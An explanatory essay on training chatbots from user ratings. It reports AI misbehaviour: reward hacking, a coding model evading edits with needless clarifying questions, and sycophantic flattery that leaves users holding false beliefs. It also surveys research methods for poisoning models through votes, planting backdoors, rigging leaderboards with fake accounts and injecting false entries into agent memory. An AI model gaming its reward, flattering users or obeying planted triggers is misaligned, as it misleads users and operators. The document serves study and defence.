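Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, but argue that real users make it harder to succeed. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas people trying to finish their work are less forgiving, so each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition.

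That last step assumes that the reward captures what users want, and reward hacking happens when it doesn't. The rest of the argument is sound for failures that users notice and dislike. A programmer who asks for a change and gets a broken tool call has no working code, and someone who greets a chatbot and gets a farewell can see that something is wrong. A company that reads complaints and watches how people use its product will find many such faults sooner than it would in a simulation.

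Even at Cursor, users did not catch the problem on their own. Each clarifying question could look sensible to the programmer who received it. The problem showed only in the falling rate of edits across many conversations, so staff had to be tracking that rate to notice it.

The argument is much weaker when people like the faulty behaviour. The small group of users who tried the GPT-4o update liked it, which gave OpenAI a reason to release it. Wider use helped expose the sycophancy within days, which supports Cursor's position, but that version was conspicuously flattering. A milder change might have earned the same approval in testing without causing enough complaints to force a withdrawal.

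Some people withdraw when they recognise flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who stopped conversing with it and used it only for practical tasks. Their departure could raise the ratings of personal conversations, because a larger share of the people still rating them would be those who enjoy the flattery.

Other users never find out that the chatbot misled them. *Who's in Charge?* found that, in the conversations it examined, most users who had acted on false beliefs validated by the chatbot still held those beliefs, even when the consequences included lost money or damaged relationships, so they had no failure to report. Cheng and colleagues found that participants were more willing to use a flattering chatbot again, so an operator who replaced thumbs ratings with a measure of return visits could reward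 the same behaviour. OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction more heavily will help only if the measure can distinguish people the chatbot has helped from people who merely enjoy talking to it.

Ratings can also miss problems that appear later. Composer gets most of its feedback within an hour. That is long enough for a programmer to see whether the code runs but may be too short to discover a security hole. A traveller who believes a false booking confirmation will be satisfied until the day of departure. The eventual complaint can improve the model only if the operator can connect it to the original answer and correct the reward that answer received.

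Targeted failures are even harder to see in an average. If a model behaves badly with only 2% of its users, and they vote as often as everyone else, even a switch from all thumbs down to all thumbs up among them raises the overall approval rate by just two percentage points. An operator would normally take that rise as a sign of progress.

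## Can malicious users change a model's weights through votes?

Some users deliberately try to make a chatbot misbehave. In March 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Within hours it was posting racist and offensive messages, and Microsoft suspended the experiment. Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay", according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016). In eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson also blamed users for abusing Tay's "commenting skills".

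Microsoft did not disclose what the vulnerability was. Some of the messages reportedly came from people asking Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning, although Tay generated others itself. The episode shows that organised users can make a chatbot say terrible things in public, but these users did not do it by voting, and it is unclear whether they changed Tay's weights.

### An attacker who can only ask and vote

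Suppose a rival company wants the internet provider's chatbot to tell customers that a certain router is a fire risk. Someone with access to the training data could add that claim directly. An ordinary user can only ask questions and vote on the answers the chatbot writes.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) lists three reasons why developers considered such a user fairly harmless. First, many honest votes should outweigh a few malicious ones. Second, earlier research suggested that preference tuning mostly changes a model's tone, style and readiness to refuse, and leaves its factual knowledge unchanged. Third, the rival can't vote for an answer that calls the router a fire risk if the chatbot never gives one.

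Users can strongly influence a chatbot's answers through the questions they ask. In the experiments, the attacker asked questions that led the model to state a false claim in some of its answers, and then voted for those answers. In the log, the operator would see the chatbot's own words with an ordinary thumbs up. When the operator later fine-tuned the model on all the ratings, the answers the attacker had voted for became poisoned examples, which are training data planted to change what a model says. The researchers then tested whether the model favoured the false claim when other people asked plain questions.

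### What the votes changed

Hilel and colleagues at MIT and IBM trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a model with 7 billion parameters, using KTO, the method that learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They began with an invented jungle animal. The training set had 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned.

Each test question came with two possible answers, the false claim and a normal one, and the researchers recorded which one the model assigned a higher probability. Before training, this was the false claim in 5% of cases. After training, it was the false claim in 51% of cases with one version of the attack and 65% with another. The figure was 97% when the attacker could write the training answers directly, so being limited to questions and votes reduced the effect by about a third for the stronger version.

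The model's score on a short test of general knowledge stayed at around 60%, so an operator who checked the new version only with such tests would have found nothing wrong.

The researchers next targeted financial news, using four false but plausible headlines, such as one reporting a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index in one day. The model's preference for the false headline rose from 34% to 80.7%. The starting figure is high because such a small model often can't tell a plausible invention from the truth, so this result is weaker evidence of what votes can do than the one for the invented animal.

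The researchers also tried to make the model write insecure code that didn't check the identity of the server it connected to, which can let an eavesdropper intercept the data. In the 2025 version of the study, the model preferred the insecure code in 53% of cases, compared with at most 3% before. In a revised version from 2026, 60% of the programs the model wrote itself were insecure. This is the most worrying result because it measures what a programmer would receive. It may also have taken many more votes. The 2025 test used 5,000 training examples, 40% of them poisoned, so the attacker had to supply 2,000 rather than 200.

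### Choosing a false claim and writing one

The attacks that used invented facts and false news succeeded in the two-option test, but at ordinary volumes of poisoned data they did not work on open-ended answers. In the revised study, GPT-4o judged these answers and counted one as poisoned only if it repeated at least part of the false claim. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 training examples were poisoned, only 16% of the answers met that standard. This is a weak result for the attacker, because anyone who supplies half of a chatbot's ratings has more or less taken over its training already.

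The two tests can disagree. Suppose a model would write a certain true sentence once in 10,000 answers and a certain false one once in a million. If training makes the false sentence 200 times as probable, the model will write it once in 5,000 answers. The false sentence now scores higher than the true one in a two-option test, but almost no customer will see it, because the model has thousands of other ways to reply. Insecure code probably carried over better because it is a normal program except for one small setting, which the model had already learned.

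The training method also matters. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the attack succeeded in only 11% and 5% of cases. The revised *LLM Hypnosis* nevertheless says in its abstract that the effects "persist under both KTO and DPO optimization" and concludes that the vulnerability does not depend on the method. The low success rates with DPO only weakly support this conclusion.

A later experiment also found DPO hard to poison. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an attempt to make models volunteer a negative opinion of AI whenever the subject came up. Even with a tenth of the training pairs poisoned, the attack succeeded only 30% of the time in one test and 7% in another. After training, the models assigned the planted answers a higher probability than the alternatives, but this only partly affected what they wrote in reply to new questions. This may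 be because DPO rewards a model for widening the gap in probability between two answers, which the model can do without becoming likely to write either of them.

But DPO is not safe in general. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used it to train 22 models on human preferences after planting mentions of a company or a political subject in 3% of the pairs. When a question included a particular short sentence, the average increase in such mentions ranged from less than 1 percentage point in one model to 82 in another. The attacker in these tests could edit the answers, which a voter cannot do. An operator who collects only thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes may well choose KTO anyway, which did worse in Hilel and colleagues' tests.

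Hilel and colleagues attacked only one model, Zephyr, and Fu and colleagues' results vary too widely to justify generalising from it. Zephyr is old and small by current standards. A larger model might resist better or worse, since Fu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from size. Hilel and colleagues also tried only a handful of false claims and one flaw in code. They did not test any commercial training system, and they acknowledge that companies may already have filters that stop such attacks.

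### Votes that pass through a reward model

Commercial developers often use votes less directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot whose developers trained models to predict thumbs up. To avoid reward hacking, they use these predictions only as an extra score when ranking candidate answers, and do not optimise the chatbot for them directly. This should also hinder malicious voters, whose votes would have to outweigh the other scores. OpenAI gave votes a more direct role in its flawed update to GPT-4o.

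*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), an older experiment with a stronger attacker, showed that a reward model can also amplify poisoned data. The attacker could write complete preference pairs, including the answers, and aimed to make a model praise or criticise a target such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, even in reply to unrelated questions. The attacker added poisoned pairs equal to 1–5% of the original data.

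The reward model scored the planted answers above good ordinary ones in 80 to 95% of comparisons, but its accuracy on normal comparisons did not change. The language model then wrote 32 answers to each question and trained on the one that the reward model scored highest. After three rounds, 18 of the 24 attacks had succeeded, meaning that mentions of the target in the wanted tone had increased and appeared in at least a tenth of the answers. Praise was easier to plant than criticism, and in the most extreme cases the language model praised the target in nearly every answer.

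This attacker had also poisoned the examples that the language model learned to imitate before the reward model was used. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimated that an attacker who could influence only the reward model would probably fail unless the unpoisoned language model already mentioned the target in more than about 5% of its answers.

Malicious voters are in a similar position when votes go only into a reward model, because training amplifies what the chatbot already says. The chatbot almost never calls the router a fire risk, so votes for that claim would have little effect on its practice answers. But if it already recommends the rival's router in one answer out of ten, votes could make it do so much more often. Introducing a new falsehood this way is harder than biasing the model towards something it already says. This protection would be weaker if the operator took its practice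 questions from customers' conversations, since the attacker's own questions could be among them.

### Do honest votes dilute malicious ones?

The size of the threat depends on whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the votes or a fixed number. An attacker who needs a tenth of the votes would have to cast about 200 on a chatbot that collects 2,000 a month, and about 100,000 on one that collects a million. If 250 votes are enough regardless of the total, attacking the larger chatbot takes no more effort than attacking the smaller one.

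Hilel and colleagues varied the amounts of ordinary and poisoned data in the financial news test. With 2,000 ordinary examples, adding 1,000 poisoned ones raised the model's preference for the false headlines from 27% to 85%. With 10,000 ordinary examples, adding 1,000 poisoned ones raised it from 32% to 73%. Using five times as much ordinary data therefore reduced the increase from 58 percentage points to 41, which is only modest protection.

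Those figures are from the 2025 version. The revised version gives 73% for a ratio of one to a hundred, which would mean only 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. The two versions therefore give the same percentage for amounts of poison that differ by a factor of ten, and one of the amounts may be an error. To change the model's preference between two headlines, an attacker needs about one malicious rating in a hundred if the smaller amount is right, or one in eleven if the larger is.

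The ordinary data in this test was also a poor substitute for votes from honest users who disagree with the attacker. It came from a research dataset on which Zephyr had already trained, and it had nothing to do with the headlines, so it didn't contradict them. On a popular subject, honest users would ask the same questions as the attacker and vote for true answers, which would presumably weaken the attack much more. Few people ask about an obscure product, so a false claim about one might meet no opposition.

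Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, under one existing training method, a single dishonest rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case, however many honest raters there are. In their setting, each rater supplies the same amount of data and wants the model to suit their own taste. The dishonest rater exaggerates a preference about some feature of the answers that nobody really cares about, so the honest ratings contain nothing to cancel it. The proof assumes a simple mathematical form for people's preferences, so it shows what could go wrong but gives little indication of how often it would.

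The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share comes from attacks in which the attacker writes the text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on public text, and trained the largest on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

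They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what happens in a rating loop. This time the trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

A backdoor especially favors the attacker because honest data never contains the trigger, so training on that data doesn't show the model how to behave normally when the trigger appears. A rival who wants every customer to hear about the fire risk can't rely on a secret phrase. The router's name could serve as a similar trigger, but only if few honest users ask about it. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The rival might therefore have to keep voting for months, as later rounds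 of honest ratings weakened the effect of earlier votes.

Results from preference data look better for the operator. Fu and colleagues found that the effect of poisoning grew with the poisoned share. But they poisoned parts of existing datasets, so the number of poisoned examples grew too, which makes it hard to tell whether the share or the number was responsible. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by Rando and Tramèr in which an attempt to plant a backdoor that works on any request failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned.

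Theory does not settle the question. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) mentions a proof that an attacker who adds new preference data may need a lot of it, and a method that succeeds by reversing a few well-chosen preference labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) gives conditions under which no attack with a given number of reversals can work. Ordinary users can add ratings but cannot reverse other people's, so only the less efficient kind of attack is open to them.

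These results suggest that an operator shouldn't count on honest votes about other subjects for protection. The vote-only experiments used at most about 10,000 ordinary examples, so the number of malicious votes an attacker would need on a large chatbot is still unknown.

### When clean data helps the attacker

Clarke and colleagues found cases in which adding clean data made poisoning work. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 600 requests for the name of a bird. Each request came from a user called Michael, and each answer was a nineteenth-century name no longer in use. When they then asked general questions and mentioned Michael, the model answered like someone from the nineteenth century only 8.1% of the time. They repeated the training with 20,000 clean examples added, in which other users asked the same thing and got current names. The rate of old-fashioned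 answers rose to 71.9% when Michael was mentioned and remained low for other names.

In the poisoned examples, the old-fashioned answers always appear with both a request for a bird and the name Michael, so training could link them to either one. Clarke and colleagues suggest that it tends to link them to the request, which is more prominent, and the poisoning then has little effect on conversations about anything else. The clean examples contain the same kind of request without the old-fashioned answers. This makes the name a better predictor of those answers, and the name can appear in any conversation.

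They describe this with a simple statistical model. The share of the unwanted behaviour that appears when someone uses the trigger in conversation is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n₁ + c/(a + q · n₂))

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q ranges from 0 for clean examples on unrelated tasks to 1 for clean examples on the same task. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues set them to 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 0.76, while adding any number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

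An experiment with those amounts of data had a similar result. The poisoned examples were lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up a habit from traces of it in the output of a copy of itself. The model never answered in German after training on 5,000 of these lists, all for Michael, but it answered him in German 72% of the time when the training data also included 100,000 clean lists for other users.

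The effect occurs only if the poisoned examples have a feature that the clean ones lack and there are enough of them, about 500 in the German experiment. General instruction data did not produce the effect in that experiment. When it replaced half of the clean lists, the rate of German answers fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the data. If poisoned examples are extremely rare, more clean data weakens the effect again.

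Nobody appears to have tested this with votes. Clarke and colleagues wrote or selected the training answers themselves, and their language models learned by imitation. But the conditions could arise in a rating loop. The rival's votes would all concern one router, while honest customers would supply thousands of similar questions and answers about other routers. Those honest examples might teach the chatbot that only the targeted router is a fire risk. A support chatbot would be more exposed than a general one because more of its honest ratings resemble the attacker's.

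An operator who trained a test model only on the suspicious ratings might find no effect and wrongly conclude that the ratings were harmless. Tests of the full model could also miss the problem unless some questions named the router.

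## How many fake votes put a bad answer into the store?

A bad answer can reach everyone who asks a similar question as soon as it passes the answer store's admission rule. A rival can ask the same question a minute later, see whether the attack worked and add more votes if it didn't. A rival who attacks the chatbot's weights instead has to wait for the next training run, and the operator may test the new version before releasing it.

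Services that use semantic caches are even more exposed. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes these caches, which save money by sending a stored answer straight to the user when a new question closely resembles an old one. Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba offer them on their cloud platforms. A basic cache saves every new answer, so an attacker needs no votes. The model also can't contradict a bad answer before the user reads it. Researchers have poisoned commercial caches in tests. A store that accepts only well-rated answers should be harder to poison, but how much harder depends on how it counts votes.

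### Counting likes and dislikes

Five fake likes would satisfy a rule that asks for five votes with nine in ten positive. A better rule takes account of how much evidence there is. Three likes out of three is a perfect record, but 90 out of 100 says more about an answer. Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, recommends ranking items by the lower end of a confidence interval for their approval rate, using a formula that Edwin Wilson worked out in 1927:

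score = (p + z²/(2n) − z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of votes, p is the share that are likes, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The score is a cautious estimate of the approval rate the answer would have if everyone voted. An answer with three likes out of three votes scores 0.44, and one with 90 out of 100 scores 0.83, so a new answer can't reach the top on a few early likes.

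Fake votes are another matter. When all the votes are likes, the formula reduces to

score = n / (n + 3.84)

Twenty fake likes therefore score 0.84, which is higher than the score of an answer with 90 honest likes out of 100. The formula treats each vote as a separate person's opinion, but one person with twenty accounts can cast all twenty votes. The record wouldn't look odd, because an answer that nine in ten users like has about a one in eight chance of getting twenty likes in a row.

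More honest votes for the good answer do little to stop a bad answer from overtaking it with fake likes. The table shows how many fake likes the bad answer needs when the good one has 90% approval.

| Honest likes for the good answer | Its score | Fake likes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.60 | 6 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.83 | 19 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 0.88 | 29 |
| 9,000 of 10,000 | 0.89 | 33 |

However many people vote, 35 fake likes are enough to rank a bad answer above a good one with 90% approval. In general, the attacker needs at most about 3.84 · p/(1 − p) fake likes, where p is the good answer's approval rate, which gives 73 for an answer with 95% approval. Honest votes don't dilute the fake ones here because they go to a different answer.

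A single honest dislike lowers the bad answer's score from 0.84 to 0.77, and the attacker then needs 28 likes instead of 19 to outrank the answer with 90 likes out of 100 votes. On BlenderBot 3, users disliked about 6% of the messages that paid raters judged bad. At that rate, an obviously bad answer would soon fall in the ranking, but the raters were judging conversational faults, not facts. A customer who reads that a certain router is a fire risk has no obvious reason to dislike the answer, and may be grateful for the warning.

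The attacker can also use fake dislikes to remove answers. If the store keeps only answers that score at least 0.80, three are enough to remove the answer with 90 likes out of 100.

Fake votes are powerful mainly because honest ones are rare. If 2.26% of answers get a like, as on BlenderBot 3, an answer needs about 900 views to collect twenty honest likes. At 0.1%, the rate for hearts on Meta AI, it needs 20,000. An answer about an obscure product might never get that many views. One person with twenty accounts can supply twenty likes in an afternoon.

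Miller also suggests ranking items by likes per view, because the number of people who see an item and don't rate it is also informative. This could make an answer store easier to attack. An honest answer with 90 likes in 4,000 views would score only 0.018 on Wilson's formula, while an answer with one fake like on a single view would score 0.21. The second score would fall only after real customers saw the answer and didn't vote. An operator who counted views would need to require a large number of them before admitting an answer.

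### One person posing as many

All of this assumes the attacker can get twenty accounts to vote. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed why this is hard to prevent. The paper is about networks of computers that share work or storage, but its argument also applies to voters.

The setting favours the defenders because every message arrives, nobody can break the encryption, and each honest participant presents one identity. However, no central authority confirms who is who. A participant then has two ways to check that two identities belong to different parties. It can set them tasks that a single party couldn't complete for both, or it can accept identities that already trusted ones vouch for.

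Computing tasks can limit the number of fake participants but can't eliminate them. A party with fifty times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as fifty participants. If the tasks are set at different times, there is no limit, because the same computer can do one after another. Vouching has a similar weakness. If a newcomer needs three parties to vouch for it, three dishonest parties can vouch for as many invented newcomers as they like.

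Without an authority, a network can rule out fake identities only if all participants have nearly equal resources, they all test every identity at the same time, and a newcomer needs more participants to vouch for it than there are dishonest participants. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for any large system.

They are unrealistic for a chatbot, whose users come and go at all hours. A puzzle before each vote would slow an attacker but wouldn't stop one who needs only twenty votes.

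Unlike Douceur's networks, a chatbot's operator can act as the authority or rely on one. An internet provider knows who its customers are and could allow one vote per contract. A free chatbot for anonymous visitors has no customer list. If its operator allows one vote per internet address, it relies on the organisations that hand out addresses, and Douceur warned that a change in how they work can undermine the check unnoticed. Even a perfect customer list would show only that twenty different people had voted, and a rival could have paid them.

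### Rigged votes on public rankings

Researchers have studied vote-rigging most closely on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes and hides the names of the two models being compared until the visitor has voted. Developers advertise high rankings, so they have a motive to cheat.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that hiding the models' names offered little protection. For most models they tested, a simple program could detect with more than 95% accuracy whether a given model had written an answer. In an attack they simulated using the site's past votes, lifting the fifth-ranked model to fourth place took 322 votes, and lifting it to first took 3,127. Lifting the lowest of 129 models by four places took 381 votes.

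The attacker would need far more questions than votes, since the site picks the models at random and the right one seldom appears. Reaching first place took 206,000 questions. Huang and colleagues estimated the price of an attack as

cost = (N/m) · a + N · c + d

Here N is the number of actions, m is how many actions the site allows per account, a is the price of an account, c is the cost of each action, and d is the cost of the program that recognises the model. On a site with no defences, d, estimated at $440, is nearly the whole cost. Chatbot Arena already had some defences, including bot detection.

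Most of the countermeasures the researchers proposed make accounts or actions more expensive, such as logins, limits on each account, and tests to show that a visitor is human. The site could also ignore repeated questions, which they estimated would add about $2.20 per action, or about $450,000 for 206,000 questions. They also tried to spot accounts with unusual voting patterns, but attackers could avoid detection by voting in line with the public ranking whenever their own model wasn't involved.

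Attacking an answer store costs much less under the same formula. The attacker chooses the question and knows which chatbot wrote the answer, so they don't need a recognition program and don't waste thousands of questions. Even at $2.20 per action, twenty votes would cost $44, plus the price of the accounts.

Rigging a ranking can also take fewer questions than Huang and colleagues assumed. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the ranking formula links all the models, so a vote between two others can also help the attacker's. In a simulation where the attacker could see the models' names, 20,000 rigged votes raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on that model. Adding up to 100,000 votes from other users reduced the gain by only about one place. When the researchers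 discarded votes that contradicted the models' past results, the model they tested still rose six or seven places.

The most recent study, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), used about 100,000 votes and found that fewer than 2,000 rigged votes could lift many of the models by two or three places. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the total, so on a ranking with five million votes it would be about 100,000. The study also found that an attacker could raise a model's rank with honest votes, which no check for dishonest votes would catch. Asking questions only in a language that a model handles unusually well, and voting for the better answer each time, lifted some models by up to 15 places.

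Popularity therefore makes a ranking harder to rig, but it may not protect an answer store. A ranking divides its votes among a few hundred models at most, whereas a store spreads them over thousands of answers, and an attacker has to win on only one question. A rigged ranking may lead people to choose a worse model, while a false answer in a store reaches customers as advice. The store's operator has the advantage that someone can read a suspicious answer and check whether it is true.

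### Planting entries through ordinary use

As with attacks on the weights, the attacker first has to get the chatbot to write the bad answer. Research on agents that keep one memory for all their users suggests that ordinary conversation is often enough to do this.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, tested an attack called MINJA on agents that shopped online, searched hospital records or answered exam questions. The attacker could use the agent only as any other user would. In one case, the attacker tried to make the agent fetch the wrong patient's data when someone later asked about a particular patient. On average, 98.2% of the attempts to plant an entry succeeded, and 76.8% of later questions about the target led the agent into the harmful reasoning.

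The conditions favored the attacker because the memory was nearly empty at the start and the hospital and exam agents saved everything. The shopping agent is closer to a rating system because it saved only successful purchases. A user can easily judge whether a purchase succeeded, but an attacker who is also the judge can approve the result. Even with this filter, the attack worked on 77% of later questions with one model and 99% with another.

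Correct entries offer some protection. When the attack was mixed with 100 harmless questions instead of 25, its success rate on one hospital database fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but stayed near 98% for the shopping agent. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the hospital attack on a memory that already held six correct records, two of them about the targeted patient. The success rate fell from 62% to about 7% with GPT-4o-mini, and from 53% to zero with a small Llama model. It rose to 38% and 27% respectively when the agent retrieved ten records for each question instead of three.

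That experiment used one pair of patients and matched records by spelling rather than meaning, so the exact figures may not apply to other systems. But the pattern makes sense, because a planted entry competes with the correct ones for a place in the prompt.

In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) needed only one conversation to plant an entry. Later questions on the same topic produced the attacker's chosen output 35.6% of the time on one memory system and 18.1% on another. To prepare the attack, the attacker needed a copy of the underlying model or a closely related one. The systems also retrieved the planted entry less often as the memory filled with other conversations.

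*MemPoison* (2026) reports that earlier attacks, including MINJA, did worse against systems that select and summarise what they save, because the summary may leave out the part the attack depends on. This favours storing short lessons instead of whole answers, though a one-sentence lesson could easily contain the false claim about the router.

In one test, an attacker who controlled the feedback achieved little. *Membrane* (2026) describes a store of past cases that helps a guard model decide which requests to block. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the share of harmful requests that got through rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, and the share of harmless requests refused rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. The system seldom retrieved the poisoned entries, and a second model removed more than a third of those it did retrieve. But this attacker was trying to change the guard's behaviour in general, whereas a rival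 who cares about one router can aim every entry at the same few questions. In the *MemoryGraft* (2025) experiments, a small number of planted "successes" made up a large share of what the agent retrieved for relevant tasks.

A false entry can also be more persuasive if its method appears to have worked before. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a group of agents working out a price. One agent correctly calculated $4,210.78 but chose $4,738.42 because a planted record described the method behind that figure as having worked for the team before. Without that record, the agents rejected the wrong figure. An operator who tells the model that its stored answers are "top-rated" may cause the same problem.

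### Has it happened?

None of these studies reports a real case of fake votes putting an answer into a chatbot's store. Chatbot Arena told Huang and colleagues in early 2025 that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking, and Fleisig and colleagues avoided testing their methods on live rankings for ethical reasons. Reported cases may be lacking partly because few chatbots are known to store answers based on public votes. Such an attack would also be hard to notice. If a log records only the number of likes, twenty from one person look the same as one each from twenty satisfied customers.

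## What happens when the loop runs for many rounds?

Most of the attacks described so far took one round of training or a few dozen votes. A working chatbot may go through the rating loop every month for years, with each version learning from answers an earlier version wrote. Errors can then build up even if every user is honest.

### When a model learns from its own text

Suppose the internet provider trained a new model from scratch each month using only a sample of the old model's answers. If one answer in a thousand concerns an old modem, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing none about it. The next model would then learn nothing about the modem, and neither would any model after it.

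Researchers call this loss model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed that language models trained repeatedly on their own output write less and less varied text, which eventually stops resembling the original data. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) reports that their experiments pointed to regularly adding fresh human data as the way to prevent collapse.

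Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that most such studies threw away the old data after each round. They trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous ones, later models got worse at predicting stories they had not seen. When the researchers kept the original stories and added the new ones, later models did as well as the first or better. Having more data does not explain this, because models trained on a growing collection of only generated stories still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the benefit came from keeping the same starting data and did not depend on humans having written it.

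They also proved a version of this for a simple statistical model. If new data replaces the old, every round adds the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates, round i adds only 1/i² as much. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the total error never exceeds about 1.64 times the error from the first round.

*SIGMA* (2026), a later paper, cites a less reassuring theoretical result, in which the damage persists even when every round includes a constant share of real data. Both results can hold because Gerstgrasser and colleagues required only that the error stop growing, and it can stop at a higher level than real data alone would give. In their tests on pictures of faces, the models lost details such as glasses even when data accumulated.

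An operator who fine-tunes an existing chatbot probably runs less risk than these experiments suggest, because the model starts with what it learned in pre-training. But the experiments also used every output, whereas a rating loop keeps only the ones users like.

### Honest selection and the loss of variety

In the model of selection that Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed, a user sees K answers and picks one. Each answer x has a weight h(x) that expresses how much users like it, and the chance of picking it is proportional to that weight. If one answer has a weight of 3 and another a weight of 1, users who see both choose the first three times out of four. The next version of the model learns to write each answer as often as users chose it. Ferbach and colleagues proved that

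new H ≥ old H + ((K − 1)/K) · Var(h) / h_max

Here H is the average weight of the answers the model writes, Var(h) is the variance of those weights, and h_max is the largest weight. Each version of the model pleases users more than the last, until they like all the remaining answers equally. By then the model writes only the answers with the highest weight.

If users choose among a very large number of answers, t rounds of selection have the same effect as one ideal round of preference tuning with β = 1/t, where β is again the penalty for drifting from the starting point. In the earlier example of the support chatbot, one round at β = 1 raised the share of agreeing answers from 10% to 23%. Repeating that mild selection would raise it to 45% after two rounds and 86% after four. An operator who compares each version only with the previous one could easily miss the trend.

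Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on a model that generates small pictures of ten kinds of object, such as planes, cats and ships. When they favoured planes in the selection, planes took over within ten rounds. They then selected the pictures that another program could classify most confidently, without meaning to favour any kind of object. The proportions of the ten kinds still became more and more unequal, because some objects are easier to recognise than others. Similarly, a chatbot's users might reward clear explanations and unintentionally favour topics that are easy to explain. When two thirds of the training pictures were real, the proportions stayed roughly even and the average score still rose.

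Users' tastes may also shift towards whatever the model shows them. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, added this to the theory and found that an early advantage can become permanent. When simulated users initially preferred planes, the share of planes grew from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, the model drifted towards cats. When 90% of the training pictures in each round were real, the proportions stayed nearly even in both cases. The evidence that real pictures prevent this drift comes mainly from the experiment, because the proof relies on worst-case assumptions. At the experiment's settings, the proof guarantees a single stable outcome only if fewer than about one in ten billion training examples is model-generated.

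Losing variety does harm only if the surviving answer is wrong for some customers. This can happen because customers own different routers. If the operator treats all questions about an orange light as the same question, the answer for the most common model can displace the right answer for a rare one.

### Adding malicious users

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, extended the theory to a loop in which some users deliberately choose badly. With a very large number of answers to choose from, the share of each answer changes from one round to the next by the rule

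new share of x = old share of x · [(1 − φ) · h(x)/H + φ · m(x)/M]

Here φ is the fraction of malicious users, m(x) is the weight they give to answer x, and M is the average of m over the answers the model currently writes. An answer spreads if users as a whole choose it more often than the model writes it.

In this example, a chatbot gives a good answer half the time and a bad one the other half. Honest users favour the good answer by 3 to 1, and malicious users favour the bad one by the same ratio. The table shows the good answer's share of the output.

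| Malicious users | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| 20% | 65% | 75% | 82% | 100% |
| 30% | 60% | 67% | 72% | 90% |
| 70% | 40% | 33% | 28% | 10% |
| 80% | 35% | 25% | 18% | 0% |

If fewer than 25% of users are malicious, the chatbot eventually gives only the good answer, and if more than 75% are, it gives only the bad one. Between those limits, the good answer's share settles at 1.5 − 2φ, where φ is the fraction of users who are malicious. With 30% malicious users, the bad answer stays at 10% of the output because malicious users choose it 25% of the time, which exactly offsets the honest users' tendency to avoid it.

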